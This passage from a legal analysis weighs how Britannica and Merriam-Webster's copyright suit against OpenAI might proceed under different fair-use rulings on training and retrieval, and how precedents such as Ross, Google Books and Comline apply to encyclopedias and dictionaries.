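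They would also have less reason to add a claim that OpenAI removed their copyright notices. OpenAI argues that removing a notice while making fair use of a text cannot violate the DMCA, and Judge Chhabria accepted that argument in the case against Meta.

**If the publishers in the older cases win,** Britannica would ask for the evidence from those cases, search OpenAI's datasets for its own articles and seek an early ruling on liability. It could also press for its injunction, although proving infringement doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI would ask for a longer stay while it appealed. If Stein refused, OpenAI could still contest which articles Britannica owns and has registered, how many separate works they make up, and whether Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued over GPT-4's training in time. A win for the Times would not resolve any of these points. OpenAI would also have more reason to settle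 than under any other outcome.

**Stein separates training from retrieval.** He could find that training was fair use but retrieval was not, a view close to that of the Wikimedia brief Rijo described. If Stein decides both questions, this may be the most likely result, because OpenAI has better precedents on training than on retrieval. Britannica's suit would shrink but would concern what ChatGPT does now. The publishers would probably ask to rewrite their first count to treat retrieval separately, and request records of each time ChatGPT opened a page on their websites.

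OpenAI would try to limit discovery to those records. It could also argue again that publishers who didn't block its crawler had consented. That argument would depend on what Britannica knew, and on whether and when it blocked the crawler. The opposite ruling, that only retrieval is fair use, is hard to imagine unless Stein objected mainly to how OpenAI obtained its training text.

**Stein could deny the motions** if he decides that a jury must first determine how often ChatGPT reproduces articles or whether it draws readers away from publishers. Britannica would then have learned little from the wait, and OpenAI would probably ask to extend the stay until the first trial was over. Britannica would have a better argument for going ahead than in April 2026, because the plaintiffs in the older cases have largely finished discovery and a new round would no longer delay them. As a compromise,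 the two sides could start exchanging documents while the older cases went to trial.

If the Times won at trial, Britannica could try to hold OpenAI to the jury's findings under *Parklane* once the judgment was final. If OpenAI won, Britannica could still argue the same points under *Taylor*.

### How far the reasoning reaches reference works

*Ross* is the ruling closest to Britannica's situation because it concerns short, factual summaries by staff editors. Thomson Reuters told its editors to keep these summaries, called headnotes, to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language. A contractor used thousands of them to write about 25,000 training memos for Ross's legal search tool. The Third Circuit found the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

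Before the appeal, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, identified three differences between *Ross* and the suits against OpenAI and other large developers. Ross's system did not generate text, the headnotes involved relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the company it had copied from. Britannica's suit is closer to *Ross* on the last two, because Britannica's articles and definitions are also factual summaries and Britannica says that people use ChatGPT in place of its websites.

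The remaining difference is large because ChatGPT writes new text for many purposes besides looking things up. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the Third Circuit stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected plaintiffs to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Stein doesn't have to follow the decision, but the federal court in Delaware does, which may be one reason Britannica sued Anthropic there two months later.

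#### Facts, definitions and arrangement

OpenAI's arguments about facts would apply easily to an encyclopedia, which is easier to portray as a store of facts than a newspaper column or a novel. OpenAI quotes a copyright treatise that supports "liberal appropriation" from newspapers because they typically contain little expression, and that is at least as true of an encyclopedia. To defend retrieval, OpenAI also cites *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), in which the Seventh Circuit said that a company could copy a protected database if it had no other way to extract the property data inside.

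OpenAI also relies on *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), which could help Britannica. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The Second Circuit agreed that anyone may restate the facts in an article, but found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and wording too closely. It also rejected Comline's fair use defense. Britannica could cite that ruling against an answer that condenses one of its articles paragraph by paragraph, though not against one that combines facts from several sources.

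*Ross* is useful to Merriam-Webster because it shows that a short text that stays close to its source can still be original. Montgomery-Reeves found a "creative spark" in the editors' choices about which legal point to cover and which facts to include. Dictionary editors make similar choices, but a one-line definition leaves much less room for choice than a paragraph does.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, the rule against protecting the only practical wordings of an idea. Authors Alliance supports OpenAI's fair-use defence, but its objection would be even stronger for a dictionary definition. The trial judge in *ROSS* individually compared 2,830 headnotes with the training memos and the court opinions, and found 2,243 cases of copying that no reasonable juror could dispute. Merriam-Webster should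 expect a similar entry-by-entry comparison. Because rival dictionaries often define a word similarly, it would need to show which wording is its own.

The argument about selection and arrangement is more useful for outputs than for training. An answer that repeats the quotations about the Hamilton-Burr duel gives a reader the benefit of the editors' choices. It's much harder to show that the quotations' order mattered when OpenAI trained a model on billions of pages.

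#### Looking things up

In the *Google* case, the Second Circuit illustrated a lost sale that doesn't count by describing a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio and finds it in a snippet from a biography. A biographer loses few sales that way, but answering such questions is a large part of an encyclopedia's business. Applying the same rule would therefore exclude much of the harm Britannica alleges.

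But the Second Circuit noted that Google had turned snippets off for books where a single snippet was likely to satisfy the reader, such as dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether showing dictionary entries would be fair use, and Merriam-Webster can argue that ChatGPT does what Google avoided. The argument is strongest when ChatGPT repeats a definition word for word. If ChatGPT explains the word in its own terms, OpenAI can still say that it took only the meaning.

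Two of OpenAI's arguments about training are also weaker for reference works. OpenAI says that old news articles have little to do with the demand for today's news, but an article on photosynthesis can keep its value for decades. A model can also often define a word or describe the duel from its training alone, whereas it needs retrieval to report yesterday's election. Training is therefore a more plausible threat to Britannica's audience than to the Times's.

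Britannica would still have to prove the harm with its own data, because Goldfarb studied news sites. It would also have to separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of Wikipedia, which has been free since 2001, and the AI answers in Google's search results.

#### The market for licences

The Third Circuit found that Ross had harmed the value of the headnotes and their potential markets, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a collection of case summaries. Britannica can cite that finding alongside *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees as harm when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", so Britannica would need evidence of what AI companies pay for reference works. Its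 failed approach to OpenAI in November 2024 shows that it was willing to sell, but doesn't establish the value of its articles.

Sag argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. If Stein accepts this argument and finds training transformative, even many licences might not help Britannica. The licences could matter more for retrieval, where OpenAI has a weaker argument that its use serves a new purpose.

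#### Newer models

By the time the case restarts, many of the models in the older cases will be out of date. The publishers' main example of memorised text comes from GPT-4, in a passage that The Decoder quotes. Stein has kept newer models out of the litigation for now. His reasoning about the purpose of training would probably apply to later models too, but the evidence about how often ChatGPT copies text might not, since OpenAI changes its safeguards and retrieval system over time.

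ChatGPT may also reproduce reference works at a higher rate than the low rates found for news articles in the News cases, because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in their training data, and other websites often repeat dictionary definitions. To find out, Britannica and Merriam-Webster would need to test their own entries on current models, with retrieval switched on and off.
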